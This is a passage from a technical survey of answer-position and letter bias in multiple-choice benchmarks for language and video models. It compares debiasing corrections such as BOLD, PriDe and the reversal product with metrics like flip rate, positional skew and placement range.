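| Video-LLaVA, NExT-QA | 20% | 50.0% | 35.3% | 34.8% |
| Video-LLaMA, NExT-QA | 20% | 44.8% | 30.6% | 37.1% |
| SeViLA, Video-MME | 25% | 39.9% | 28.6% | 37.8% |
| Video-LLaVA, STAR | 25% | 34.7% | 26.6% | 29.9% |

On NExT-QA, SeViLA answered more than half of the questions correctly without seeing them. On STAR, whose designers tried to prevent such shortcuts, Video-LLaVA did little better than chance without the video. (SeViLA's reported results on STAR are identical with real and with black frames, down to the count for each option, so they can't settle the matter for that model.)

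Text-only models can similarly get some questions right from the answer choices alone. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the choices from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 model-test combinations, the models were more accurate than always guessing the most common letter, by up to 33 percentage points. Llama-2-70B had the highest score, 58.5% on HellaSwag. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have given the answers away.

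They also looked for other explanations. The models did little better than the baseline when the prompt contained the question but no way to tell the options apart, so there was no strong sign that they had memorised the answer key. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower when they judged each option alone than when they saw all four together, which suggests that they compared the options with one another. Sometimes a model could also reconstruct the question. In 43 cases, Llama-2 guessed a question that one of the ARC choices could answer and then picked the correct choice. In 42% of these cases, the guessed question meant the same as the original.

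Newer models also score well above chance. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with 12 models, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC from the choices alone. They also read the models' written reasoning. When a model tried to infer the missing question on ARC, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it answered correctly and 9% if it didn't. Some strategies were cruder. One question asked whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. Seeing only the choices, a Gemini model picked the engine because it was the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. After the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer answered correctly.

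Missing images cause the same difficulty as missing videos. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six visual benchmarks. One was Video-MME, which BOLD also uses. Without the images or videos, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. This ratio includes lucky guesses, so it overstates what the models worked out. For example, a model that usually scores 75% on a four-option test would keep a third of its accuracy by guessing at random. *MMGist* (2026) reports raw text-only accuracies of 66.7% on AI2D, a test about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge.

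*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of 4,751 image questions. This figure is hard to interpret for the multiple-choice questions, because a question counts even if only one model made a lucky guess.

Asadi and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 scored markedly lower when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the image was left out with no mention of it. A prior estimated from an attacked input may therefore depend on whether the prompt mentions the missing part. BOLD supplies black frames without comment, which keeps the prompt close to the one whose answers it is meant to correct.

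### What leftover evidence does to the correction

The harm depends on whether a method subtracts each question's own attacked prediction or an average. Suppose the observed prediction for a video question is (0.20, 0.60, 0.10, 0.10), the correct answer is a1, and the prediction without the video is (0.10, 0.70, 0.10, 0.10) because the text is enough to identify the answer. Dividing the observed prediction by the prediction without the video gives 2.00 for a0, 0.86 for a1 and 1.00 for each of the others. The answer changes from a1 to a0, although the model had no bias.

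This is a risk for CADE, a method from *SDGBiasBench* (2026), a benchmark about the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. CADE uses the model's prediction from the question alone as the bias estimate for that question, and combines it with predictions made when the image or the written context is added. It limits the risk by keeping the model's ordinary answer when the model's confidence is above a threshold.

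BOLD subtracts an average over thousands of questions. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the options, the leftover evidence favours a0 on some questions and a1 on others, so it can't push the average towards any one option. But it does make the estimated prior too weak, as happens when plain probabilities are averaged over reordered options. In that case, with evidence of 9:1, a true prior of 0.67 came out as 0.56. Leftover evidence therefore mainly leaves bias in place. If some options were correct more often than others, subtracting the average would also remove real knowledge, as with batch calibration.

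The options attack largely avoids the problem, since a list of bare names contains no right answer. But its input looks least like a real question, and SeViLA's sudden preference for the last option under this attack shows how misleading the resulting estimate can be.

### Choosing the weights

Plain BOLD gives the three attacks equal weight, even if one of them is misleading. Weighted BOLD multiplies each attacked prediction by its own weight:

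prior(y) = softmax[ w₁ · P(y | no video) + w₂ · P(y | no question) + w₃ · P(y | no option texts) ]

In the main version, each weight lies between 0 and 1, and a weight of 0 switches that attack off. The method chooses the weights that give the lowest recall spread. Recall spread jumps when a small change in the weights flips an answer, so its slope can't guide the search. The method therefore uses COBYLA, a 1994 algorithm that needs no slopes. COBYLA tries several sets of weights, fits a linear approximation to the results, moves in the direction that looks best within the permitted range, and repeats.

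The search uses five-fold cross-validation. It splits the sample questions into two parts in five ways, each time choosing weights on one part and checking the same measures on the other. The final global prior is the average of the five resulting priors.

Weighted BOLD had a lower recall spread than plain BOLD in all 12 cases, by 0.04 to 2.3 points, but slightly lower accuracy in five. For Video-LLaVA on STAR, the spread fell from 18.3 to 17.5 and accuracy rose from 37.2% to 37.5%. The improvement could hardly have been large, because a weight of at most 1 can reduce an attack's contribution but not increase it. If all three attacks favour a1 over a3, the weighted correction between those two options can't be larger than the unweighted one.

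Loginova and colleagues also tried weights between −1 and 1. With a negative weight, the correction raises the probability of an option that the model favours under that attack, instead of lowering it. The total shift still can't exceed 3. Recall spread often fell much further with these weights, but the results were less stable. For Video-LLaVA on STAR, the spread fell to 13.3 points, with an accuracy of 38.3%, when the sample contained half of the questions, and to 6.9 points, with an accuracy of 39.9%, when it contained a quarter. On Video-MME, the negative weights cut Video-LLaVA's spread from 24.1 to 14.1 but lowered its accuracy from 34.3% to 34.0%. Loginova and colleagues warn that minimising recall spread may worsen other measures of bias, and they prefer the version without negative weights.

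A more basic problem with both weighted versions is that they need the correct answers to calculate recall. Loginova and colleagues wanted a method that does not rely on these answers and describe theirs as unsupervised, which is true of plain BOLD. But the algorithm they give for Weighted BOLD searches for the weights that minimise recall spread on the sample, which for STAR means knowing the answers to about 3,500 questions. They also apply the final prior to the whole dataset, including the questions used to choose the weights. Having only three weights limits overfitting, but the reported spread does not come from a clean test on new questions.

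A user with that many labelled questions could use simpler methods, such as RBCorr, which needs only 100. If the correct answers are known to be spread evenly across the options, the search could also minimise how unevenly the model chooses among them, which requires no answer key.

### A related method for image questions

Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, published a correction for questions about images at the EMNLP conference. It doesn't remove one part of a question at a time. It averages two estimates of the kinds described earlier:

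- The general bias is the average prediction on several templates without meaningful content, with the options in random order.
- The contextual bias is the average prediction on a random 10% of the real questions.

The method shifts each estimate so that its values average zero, takes the mean of the two, and subtracts a multiple of the result, B, from the model's logits:

debiased logit(y) = logit(y) − s · B(y)

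s = α / (1 + exp(confidence − τ))

Here confidence is the highest logit minus the mean logit, and the defaults are α = 1 and τ = 2. The correction is stronger when the model is less confident. At a confidence of 2, s is 0.5. This confidence corresponds to a probability of about 0.83 for the top answer if the other three are equally likely.

Like BOLD, this method subtracts probabilities where the product formula uses their logarithms. Two values of B can differ by at most 1, and s never exceeds 0.88 with the default settings, so the correction changes the log-odds between two options by at most 0.88. If both estimates are (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15), subtracting their logarithms would lower A's log-odds by 1.30, but this method lowers them by at most 0.35, and by 0.20 at a confidence of 2.

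Atabuzzaman and colleagues built a benchmark of 63,894 questions that ask which description fits a photograph of, for example, a bird, dog or aircraft. They set the difficulty by how closely the wrong descriptions resemble the right one. Preferences for particular answer letters grew with difficulty. On easy bird questions, the model LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose the letters about evenly, but on hard ones it chose A nearly three times as often as A was correct. This happened even when A was listed last, so the bias was towards the letter rather than its position.

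The correction raised LLaVA's accuracy by an average of 8.5 points over ten sets of medium questions and 3.1 points over ten sets of hard ones. The largest gain was on medium dog questions with the breed named in the options, from 45.0% to 66.3%. The correction was a small shift, so the model must have been nearly undecided on at least a fifth of those questions. Gains were smaller on hard questions even though the bias was stronger there, perhaps because the model had less knowledge for the correction to recover.

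Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a more accurate model, gained an average of 0.7 points over 13 sets but lost up to 0.7 on two of them. Atabuzzaman and colleagues also had another model rewrite some of the questions in a more natural style, such as asking for the main colour of the bird's body, and LLaVA gained between 1.2 and 5.0 points on these. They claim that the method significantly reduces selection bias, but they report no direct measurement of that bias after the correction, only accuracy.

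## Measuring whether the bias has gone

Accuracy alone can't show whether a correction has removed a model's preference for certain letters. Suppose two models each get 60% on a four-option test with the correct answers spread evenly over the letters. One scores 60% whichever letter is correct. The other has a strong bias, scoring 80% when the correct answer is A, 60% for B, 55% for C and 45% for D.

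Seven other measures are in use, and they need different amounts of data. In the table, K is the number of options per question.

| Measure | Orders of the options | Correct answers needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | Yes |
| Recall spread (RStd) | 1 | Yes |
| Letter divergence (CKLD) | 1 | Only how often each letter is correct |
| Fluctuation rate | 2 | No |
| Permutation Bias Metric (PBM) | All, or a sample | No, but it needs probabilities |
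| Flip rate | K | No |
| Positional skew | K | No |
| Placement range | K | Yes |

### Measures that use one order

If r₁ to r_K are the recalls for the K letters and r̄ is their average, then

recall spread = √( [(r₁ − r̄)² + … + (r_K − r̄)²] / K )

Zheng and colleagues chose recall spread over a count of the chosen letters. If A is correct more often than D, even an unbiased model chooses A more often, so a count would show a bias that isn't there. Recall spread avoids this problem, but it is reliable only if the correct answers are placed at random. If the questions with answer D are harder, D's recall is lower even without bias.

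Small tests also produce some recall spread by chance. With 100 questions per letter and a true accuracy of 60% at every letter, an unbiased model would typically show a spread of about 4 points.

Choi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, compare letter frequencies instead. Their measure is the Choice Kullback–Leibler Divergence, or CKLD:

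CKLD = p₁ · log(p₁/q₁) + … + p_K · log(p_K/q_K)

Here p is the share of questions for which a letter is correct, and q is the share for which the model chooses it. CKLD is zero when the two sets of shares match and grows as the difference between them increases.

They argue that recall spread fails when the answer key is uneven. In their simulation, a model answers half of the questions correctly and guesses on the rest. The table shows two cases in which A is correct for 55% of the questions and each other letter for 15%.

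| How the model guesses | Recall for A | Recall for B, C and D | Recall spread | CKLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% for each letter | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0 | 0.046 |
| 55% A, 15% for each other letter | 77.5% | 57.5% | 8.7 points | 0 |

Selection bias is a preference for certain letters regardless of the answers they label, and only the second model has one. By that definition, recall spread measures the bias correctly here and CKLD does not. Choi and colleagues, however, want a measure that is lowest in the second case, where the model picks each letter as often as the key does. CKLD is more reliable when each letter is correct equally often.

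CKLD also has no upper limit. In *Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024), LLaMA-2-7B never chose D on ARC, which makes its CKLD infinite. LLaMA-2-70B chose A for 7% of the questions and C for 42%, and its CKLD works out at only 0.15.

These measures use only one order of the options, so they can't show whether an answer would change if the options were reordered. A model that is biased towards each of the four letters on a quarter of the questions may have similar recall for all four despite this bias.

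### Measures that compare orders

Wei and colleagues ask every question twice, the second time with the options reversed, and count the changed answers:

fluctuation rate = questions with different chosen contents in the two orders / all questions

They reverse the options in three ways to separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. They reverse only the letters, move each letter and its content together, or reverse only the contents, which is the ordinary kind of reordering. Results for two small models on WinoGrande, a test with two options per question, show how this works.

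| Model | Only letters reversed | Letters and contents reversed together | Only contents reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 4.3% | 96.6% | 100.0% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 88.7% | 3.8% | 99.6% |

The models look the same on the ordinary test in the last column, but the other columns show that the 7B model was choosing a place in the list and the 13B model a letter. In 17 of 18 comparisons using PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5, changing the order altered more answers than changing the letters. Zheng and colleagues concluded instead that letters matter more, though they used recall spread and an earlier version of GPT-3.5.

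Testing only the original and reversed orders can miss some changes, because a model may give the same answer in both but a different one in a third order. The fluctuation rate also excludes shifts in confidence that don't change the answer.

To include such changes, Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, measure how much each option's probability varies between orders. For one question, their Permutation Bias Metric is

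PBM = [Var P(option 1) + … + Var P(option K)] / K

Each variance is calculated across all orders of the options, using the probability of the same option's content whichever letter it has. The score for a test is the average over its questions.

PBM can fall without any answer changing. In the earlier two-option example, the model gave content X a probability of 0.75 in one order and 0.43 in the other, so the PBM is 0.026. A temperature of 2 changes the probabilities to 0.63 and 0.46 and reduces the PBM by almost three quarters, to 0.007, but the model still answers A in both orders. Guda and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a model that gives every option the same probability has a perfect score. They had to guard against this when they used PBM to fine-tune models.

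A correction can reduce bias by one measure and increase it by another. Averaged over Guda and colleagues' three small models and four datasets, PriDe lowered recall spread by 24% but raised CKLD by 43% and nearly tripled PBM. These are averages of percentage changes, so a few cases with low starting values may have inflated them. But PBM also rose substantially in individual cases. For Phi-2 on ARC, it went from 0.027 to 0.151 while accuracy stayed at 55%.

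A PBM of zero doesn't imply good answers either. Averaging over the orders makes PBM zero by construction, but it also lowered Phi-2's accuracy on ARC from 55.2% to 45.5%.

### Flip rate and positional skew

Ok and colleagues ask each question once per rotation of its options. A question flips if the model's chosen content changes between any of the rotations:

flip rate = questions that flip / all questions

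For example, a school science question asks which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options are heat, light, solar and electrical, in that order. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, correctly answers A. It still answers A in the three other rotations, where A is electrical, solar or light.

| Position of "heat" | Option at A | Probability of A | Probability of "heat" |
|---|---|---|---|
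| B | electrical | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| C | solar | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| D | light | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The model picks the same letter in every order, but the answer at that letter changes, so the question counts as a flip. The model is right in one order out of four. An ordinary test uses only the first order and would give it full credit.

Flip rate shows how many answers depend on the order, but it doesn't show which letters attract them. For that, Ok and colleagues take only the questions that flip and calculate the share of their answers that falls on each letter. If these shares are g₁ to g_K, then

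positional skew = √( [(g₁ − 1/K)² + … + (g_K − 1/K)²] / K )

The skew is zero if the changing answers are spread evenly over the letters. It is highest if they all fall on one letter.

### Why the two multiply

A common measure of bias is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of the answers, pooled over all questions and rotations. Ok and colleagues call this the pooled SD and prove that it equals the flip rate times the positional skew.

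The proof starts with the questions that don't flip. If Phi-3-mini had chosen "heat" in all four rotations, it would have answered A, B, C and D once each. The same holds for any stable answer, right or wrong, because every option visits every letter once. Stable questions therefore give each letter a share of exactly 1/K. Combining them with the flipping questions gives, for each letter,

pooled share = (1 − flip rate) · 1/K + flip rate · share among flipping questions

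Subtracting 1/K from both sides leaves

pooled share − 1/K = flip rate · (share among flipping questions − 1/K)

The stable questions have dropped out. Each letter's deviation from an even share is the flip rate times its deviation among the flipping questions, so the standard deviations have the same ratio:

pooled SD = flip rate × positional skew

Two models that behave differently can therefore have the same pooled SD. For example, model X flips on 40% of questions, and its changing answers lean mildly towards A. Model Y flips on only 20%, but its changing answers lean towards A twice as strongly.

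| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Shares of A, B, C and D among flipping questions | 0.35, 0.25, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.45, 0.25, 0.25, 0.05 |
| Positional skew | 0.071 | 0.141 |
| Pooled shares of A, B, C and D | 0.29, 0.25, 0.25, 0.21 | 0.29, 0.25, 0.25, 0.21 |
| Pooled SD | 0.028 | 0.028 |

On 1,000 questions, each asked in four rotations of the answer options, models X and Y both choose A 1,160 times, B and C 1,000 times each, and D 840 times. Model X's answer depends on the option order for 400 questions, but model Y's does for only 200. No statistic based on the pooled letter counts can distinguish the two models.

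Ok and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that the pooled SD and the flip rate moved in opposite directions in 30% of the pairs. The figure was 16% among pairs where both changes were too large to be sampling noise.

The equation holds for any set of orders in which each option appears at each letter equally often, such as the full set of K! orders. With random sets of four orders, the pooled SD typically differed from the product by about a sixth. In an unbalanced set, a stable answer can appear at some letters more often than others. Subtracting this unevenness makes the equation exact again and can be done without knowing the correct answers.

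### Placement range

The placement range comes from moving every correct answer to one letter at a time:

placement range = highest accuracy at any letter − lowest accuracy at any letter

The rotations already contain the data for the placement range, since each question has one rotation with its correct answer at A, one with it at B, and so on. Stable questions add the same amount to the accuracy at every letter, so only flipping questions can create a gap between letters. The placement range therefore can't exceed the flip rate, which limits it to at most 40 points for model X and 20 for model Y.

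Recall spread calculated over all rotations equals the flip rate times the standard deviation, across letters, of accuracy on flipping questions.

The actual placement range depends on which options are correct, as well as on the flip rate and the skew. For example, a model might pick w, x, w and x in the four rotations of a question with the contents w, x, y and z, answering A twice and C twice. If w is correct, the model is right when w is at A or C and wrong when it is at B or D, so a test made of such questions has a placement range of 100 points. If y is correct, the model is always wrong and the range is zero, although the flip rate and skew are the same. The placement range can therefore be small even when many answers change between rotations. In practice, accuracy on questions whose answers flip is usually higher when the correct option is at a letter the model favours on them.

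### What the two factors track

Ok and colleagues measured both factors for 41 open models on 12 benchmarks, though they didn't run every model on every benchmark. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1. The correlation between flip rate and accuracy was −0.95, so more accurate models tended to flip less.

Part of this is arithmetic. A flipping question gets at least one wrong answer in K rotations, which means that

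flip rate ≤ K · (1 − accuracy)

A model with 95% accuracy on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them. This limit disappears when accuracy is 75% or lower, but the correlation among four-option results in that range was still −0.88.

Uncertainty is a more likely explanation for the rest. Questions flipped mostly when the model's two leading options had similar probabilities in the original order. The gap between those probabilities was smaller for a random question that flipped than for a random one that didn't about 85% of the time. Wei and colleagues had already found that most of their models fluctuated more on harder subjects. These correlations don't prove that uncertainty causes the flips.

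The skew correlated much more weakly with accuracy, at −0.33, and depended more on the answer prior. Ok and colleagues estimated each model's letter prior from 5% of the questions and measured the skew on the rest. Models with more uneven priors had larger skews, with a correlation of 0.75 when the prior was estimated by averaging the letter probabilities. The changing answers also leaned towards the letters with higher prior probability. As a check, they divided the predictions by PriDe's estimate of the prior, which lowered the skew by about a third. Dividing by the same estimate with its letters shuffled raised the skew by about as much.

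The skew is therefore mostly a measure of the bias that prior subtraction is meant to remove, while the flip rate depends mostly on how close the model's scores for the options are.

### A test protocol

To test a correction, a user can proceed as follows:

1. Set aside a random sample of questions, such as 5%, and use it to estimate the prior and choose any settings, including the correction strength. Don't use these questions again.
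2. Run the model on every remaining question in all K rotations. Leave out questions with options such as "none of the above".
3. Apply the correction separately to each rotation, and keep the uncorrected answers for comparison.
4. Calculate accuracy over all rotations, flip rate, positional skew and placement range, both before and after the correction.
5. Count the questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer in every rotation. A correction can lower the flip rate by making wrong answers consistent.
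6. Calculate an uncertainty interval for each change.

For step 6, the user can resample the test questions with replacement and recalculate every measure. Repeating this 1,000 times and taking the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. All rotations of a question must stay together, because its answers are not independent. With 500 questions and a flip rate of 20%, the interval is roughly 16.5% to 23.5%. The skew can be misleading when few questions flip. With 20 such questions, answers chosen at random would still give a skew of about 0.05.

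On the tests that Ok and colleagues ran in all 24 orders, the average flip rate was 37.7% with the four rotations and 47.2% with all orders. The two rates ranked the models and benchmarks almost identically, so rotations are enough for comparisons, but the rate they give is only a lower bound on the rate with all orders.

Models that sample their answers also need a repeat run with the order unchanged, because their answers may differ between identical runs. Ok and colleagues asked three closed models the same MMLU questions twice in the original order and compared the changes in their answers with those caused by a new order.

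| Model | Flip rate over four rotations | Answers changed by repeating | Answers changed by reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| gpt-6-luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only gpt-6-luna changed its answers clearly more often after reordering than after a plain repeat. Without the repeat, a user would have blamed the order for changes that were mostly random.

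The test should use the same prompt that the model will have in use. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2's placement range on MMLU was 2.2 points with five example questions and 8.1 points when the examples included reasoning. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026), which tests models that assign items to ordered categories, concludes that robustness depends on the whole set-up, including the prompt, and not on the model alone. None of the corrections it tested eliminated the bias.

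Standard significance tests can supplement the intervals. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of reasoning models on the US law school admission test, uses three. McNemar's test compares accuracy in the original and a shuffled order, using only the questions that the model got right in one and wrong in the other. A chi-square test checks whether the model chooses the letters equally often. An equivalence test checks whether the difference in accuracy is reliably smaller than two points, which is necessary because failing to find a difference does not show that two scores are equal.

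None of the three replaces the flip rate. If 8% of answers change from right to wrong and another 8% change from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same and McNemar's test detects no difference, even though at least 16% of the answers depend on the order.

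## Why accuracy can rise while the bias remains

In 2026, Ok and colleagues compared prior subtraction with a method that combines two orders of the options, using the flip rate, positional skew and placement range. Both methods made accuracy depend much less on which letter held the correct answer, but only combining orders made the model change its answers much less often.

### A comparison of corrections

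For the main comparison, they used their 41 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and the ten benchmarks with four or ten options per question. For each model and benchmark, they estimated the prior on 5% of the questions, ran the model on the rest in every rotation, and applied each correction separately to each rotation. They always took the most probable letter as the answer, so random sampling couldn't change an answer.

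The comparison covers three corrections and their combinations:

- PriDe divides by its global prior, as before.
- The batch method divides by the average letter probability over all rotations of the sample questions. Ordinary batch calibration would use the test questions themselves.
- The reversal product, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2024, runs each question a second time with the options in reverse order. It multiplies each option's two probabilities and picks the option with the largest product.

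For example, suppose option X has a probability of 0.50 in one order and 0.20 in the reverse, while option Y has 0.40 and 0.55. The products are 0.10 for X and 0.22 for Y, so the method picks Y, although the model would have picked X in the first order.

The table shows the average results. Changes are in percentage points, except for skew, which is given as a relative change. Rank reversals are the share of model pairs whose order by accuracy changes between rotations. A wrong answer is stable if the model gives it in every rotation.

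| Correction | Flip rate | Positional skew | Placement range | Rank reversals | Accuracy | Stable wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | −0.8 | −32% | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Batch | −1.3 | −39% | 8.2 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| PriDe, then batch | −1.2 | −42% | 7.7 | 15.8% | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Reversal product | −15.0 | −24% | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
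| PriDe, then reversal product | −15.7 | −37% | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |
| Batch, then reversal product | −16.0 | −46% | 4.6 | 10.5% | +2.9 | +6.8 |

PriDe and the reversal product both lowered the recall spread over all rotations from 6.4 to 3.6 points, but their flip rates differ. This spread, the pooled SD, is the flip rate times the skew, so a correction can lower it by reducing either factor. PriDe lowers it almost entirely by reducing the skew.

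### Why the answers keep flipping

The margin rule explains how the skew can fall while the flip rate stays the same. Suppose a question has two options, X and Y. Its content favours X by c in log-odds, and the model's letter preference on this question favours A over B by b. With X at A, A leads by c + b. With X at B, B leads by c − b. The model picks X in both orders only if c is greater than the absolute value of b.

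Subtracting a global prior that favours A by g replaces each question's b with b − g. As in the earlier two-option examples, g is too small for some questions and too large for others. The four questions below have an average b of 0.5, so g is 0.5.

| Question | Content lead of X (c) | Preference for A (b) | Before | Leftover preference (b − g) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | A in both orders | 0.0 | X in both orders |
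| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | X in both orders | −0.4 | B in both orders |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | A in both orders | 0.7 | A in both orders |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.2 | X in both orders | −0.3 | X in both orders |

The number of questions that flip stays at two out of four after the correction, because question 1 stops flipping and question 2 starts. The changing answers all fell on A before the correction and are now split between A and B, so the skew drops to zero.

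Suppose X is correct in all four questions. Before the correction, the model scores 100% when the correct answers are at A and 50% when they are at B. Afterwards, it scores 75% in both cases. The placement range has fallen from 50 points to zero, but half of the answers still depend on the order. On a test with every correct answer at B, accuracy would rise by 25 points, but averaged over both orders it would stay at 75%.

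If a model picks the same letter in both orders of a two-option question, it is right in exactly one of them, whichever letter it favours. Correcting its preference for that letter therefore changes which order gives the right answer, but average accuracy improves only if more questions become right in both orders. This relationship is less exact with more options, but it helps explain why PriDe's average gain was only half a point.

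In the measured results, 3.5% of questions stopped flipping under PriDe and 2.7% started. Among the questions that had flipped before the correction, the share of answers on the letter with the highest estimated prior fell from 34.9% to 22.8%, close to an even share.

How many flips a shared correction can remove depends on how much the preference varies between questions. Suppose the preference follows a bell curve across questions, and small content leads of every size are equally common. If the mean preference is as large as the standard deviation, subtracting it lowers the number of flips by about a third. If the mean is half as large as the standard deviation, the reduction is only 11%.

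This calculation shows that varying preferences could produce the results, but not that they did. Without separating their effects, Ok and colleagues name three possible causes of the remaining flips: errors in the estimated prior, preferences specific to each question, and other departures from the product formula.

Rotating a test with an even answer key leaves the correct answers spread over all the letters, so a shared letter preference lowers a model's accuracy by roughly the same amount in every rotation. The differences between rotations come mainly from changes in the model's answers to individual questions. Those answers change nearly as much with PriDe as without it, which helps explain its effect on rank reversals.

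### Checks on the estimated prior

The earlier check with shuffled letters, which raised the skew instead of lowering it, also measured accuracy and the flip rate, and included two-option benchmarks.

| Prior | Correction strength | Accuracy | Positional skew | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 0.5 | +0.40 | −27% | −2% |
| Letters shuffled | 0.5 | −0.17 | +14% | +3% |
| As estimated | 1 | +0.47 | −36% | −2% |
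| Letters shuffled | 1 | −0.58 | +34% | +7% |

PriDe's estimate therefore contains information about which letters a model favours. Subtracting it at half strength gave about 85% of the full accuracy gain but removed noticeably less of the skew, so a user who tunes α on accuracy alone could easily stop too early.

The researchers added four artificial letter preferences to the logits to test the corrections against a bias of known shape. PriDe largely removed all four, but the reversal product removed only some of them, because it pairs A with D and B with C. An option at A in one order is at D in the reverse, so multiplying its two probabilities adds together the model's preferences for A and D.

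| Preference added to A, B, C, D | Combined effect on an option at A or D | Combined effect on an option at B or C |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1, −1, −1, +1 | +2 | −2 |
| +3, −1, −1, −1 | +2 | −2 |

The first two shapes cancel exactly, and in the experiment they changed none of the reversal product's answers. Almost all of the preference for outer letters remained, as did part of the preference for A alone. The models' own preferences mix these shapes. On four-option questions, about half of a typical preference, measured by its standard deviation, remains after the pairing. This helps explain why the reversal product lowered the skew less than PriDe did, and why combining the two methods works better than using either alone.

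Combining two corrections for the answer prior helped much less. The batch method already removes most of what PriDe would remove, and neither method compares the answers a model gives to the same question when the options are in different orders.

### Stable answers that are wrong

The reversal product stopped 15.9% of questions from flipping and caused 0.9% to start. About two in five of the questions that stopped flipping ended up with a stable wrong answer. This explains how stable wrong answers could rise by 6.2 points while accuracy also rose by 2.8 points. The share of questions answered correctly in every rotation must have grown by roughly nine points.

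When a question became stably wrong, the model had usually favoured that wrong option already. In 90% of these cases, that option was the single most common choice over all the rotations and their reversals. In 38%, the model had been wrong in every rotation before the correction but had switched between wrong options.

These stable errors often don't lower accuracy, but they are harder to notice, because a user who treats a changed answer as a sign of uncertainty no longer gets that warning. The reversal product doesn't guarantee stable answers either, since each rotation is paired with its own reversal. A majority vote over one fixed set of orders does guarantee them, because it returns the same answer whatever order the question arrives in.

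The researchers also checked whether these results depend on using rotations. They ran a smaller group of models in all 24 orders and compared the 12 sets of four orders that put every option at each letter once and never include both an order and its reverse. The effects were similar in all 12 sets. PriDe changed the flip rate by at most 0.4 points, while the reversal product lowered it by 9 to 11 points.

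### What a narrower placement range is worth

PriDe works better than its small accuracy gain suggests. Zheng and colleagues designed it to make models robust to changes in the positions of the correct answers, and it cut the average placement range by more than 40%. Among the models with all 24 orders, it narrowed the range by 18.3 points with rotations, compared with 11.6 for the reversal product.

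Position bias matters whenever the answer key is uneven. If a test has more correct answers at A than at D, a model that favours A gets an undeserved advantage over one that favours D. Subtracting the prior reduces that advantage and takes little more than one run per question, while the reversal product takes two. The batch method also avoids a second run for every question, and it narrowed the placement range as much as the reversal product did.

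In 6% of the model-benchmark combinations, however, PriDe lowered the skew but widened the placement range. The flip rate matters more for a user who asks each question once and acts on the answer, because it measures how often a different option order could have changed the decision.

### Similar results elsewhere

*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* reports accuracy and consistency for PriDe on other models and tasks. On four-option tests, consistency is the average share of the 24 option orders in which a model gives its most common answer. On tests where the model picks the better of two responses, consistency is the share of pairs for which it makes the same choice in both orders. The table shows the range of outcomes.

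| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 73.0% | 79.1% | 82.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TinyMMLU (a small sample of MMLU) | 54.2% | 59.7% | 68.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, TinyMMLU | 76.5% | 79.9% | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA (graduate-level science) | 40.4% | 49.7% | 59.9% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PreferenceBench (response pairs) | 60.8% | 81.6% | 22.6% | 69.1% |
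| Llama-3.1-8B, JudgeBench (response pairs) | 35.0% | 49.1% | 34.8% | 16.2% |

In the first three rows, accuracy rose by 3 to 6 points while consistency barely changed or fell slightly. On GPQA and PreferenceBench, both measures improved a lot, so prior subtraction can make answers more stable when a shared preference causes most of the instability.

JudgeBench is the strangest case. Llama's accuracy rose by 14 points while its consistency fell by more than half. The model had chosen the right response in both orders for 6.1% of the pairs and the wrong one in both for 28.7%. After PriDe, these shares were 7.2% and 9.0%. Many pairs that had been consistently wrong now flipped, and a pair that flips earns half credit. Accuracy rose mainly because the model became less consistent, and it ended up close to a coin toss. (The starting shares imply an accuracy of about 39% instead of 35%, perhaps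 because some outputs contained no valid choice. That doesn't change the explanation.)

BOLD also raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy on STAR while leaving a recall spread of 18.3 points.

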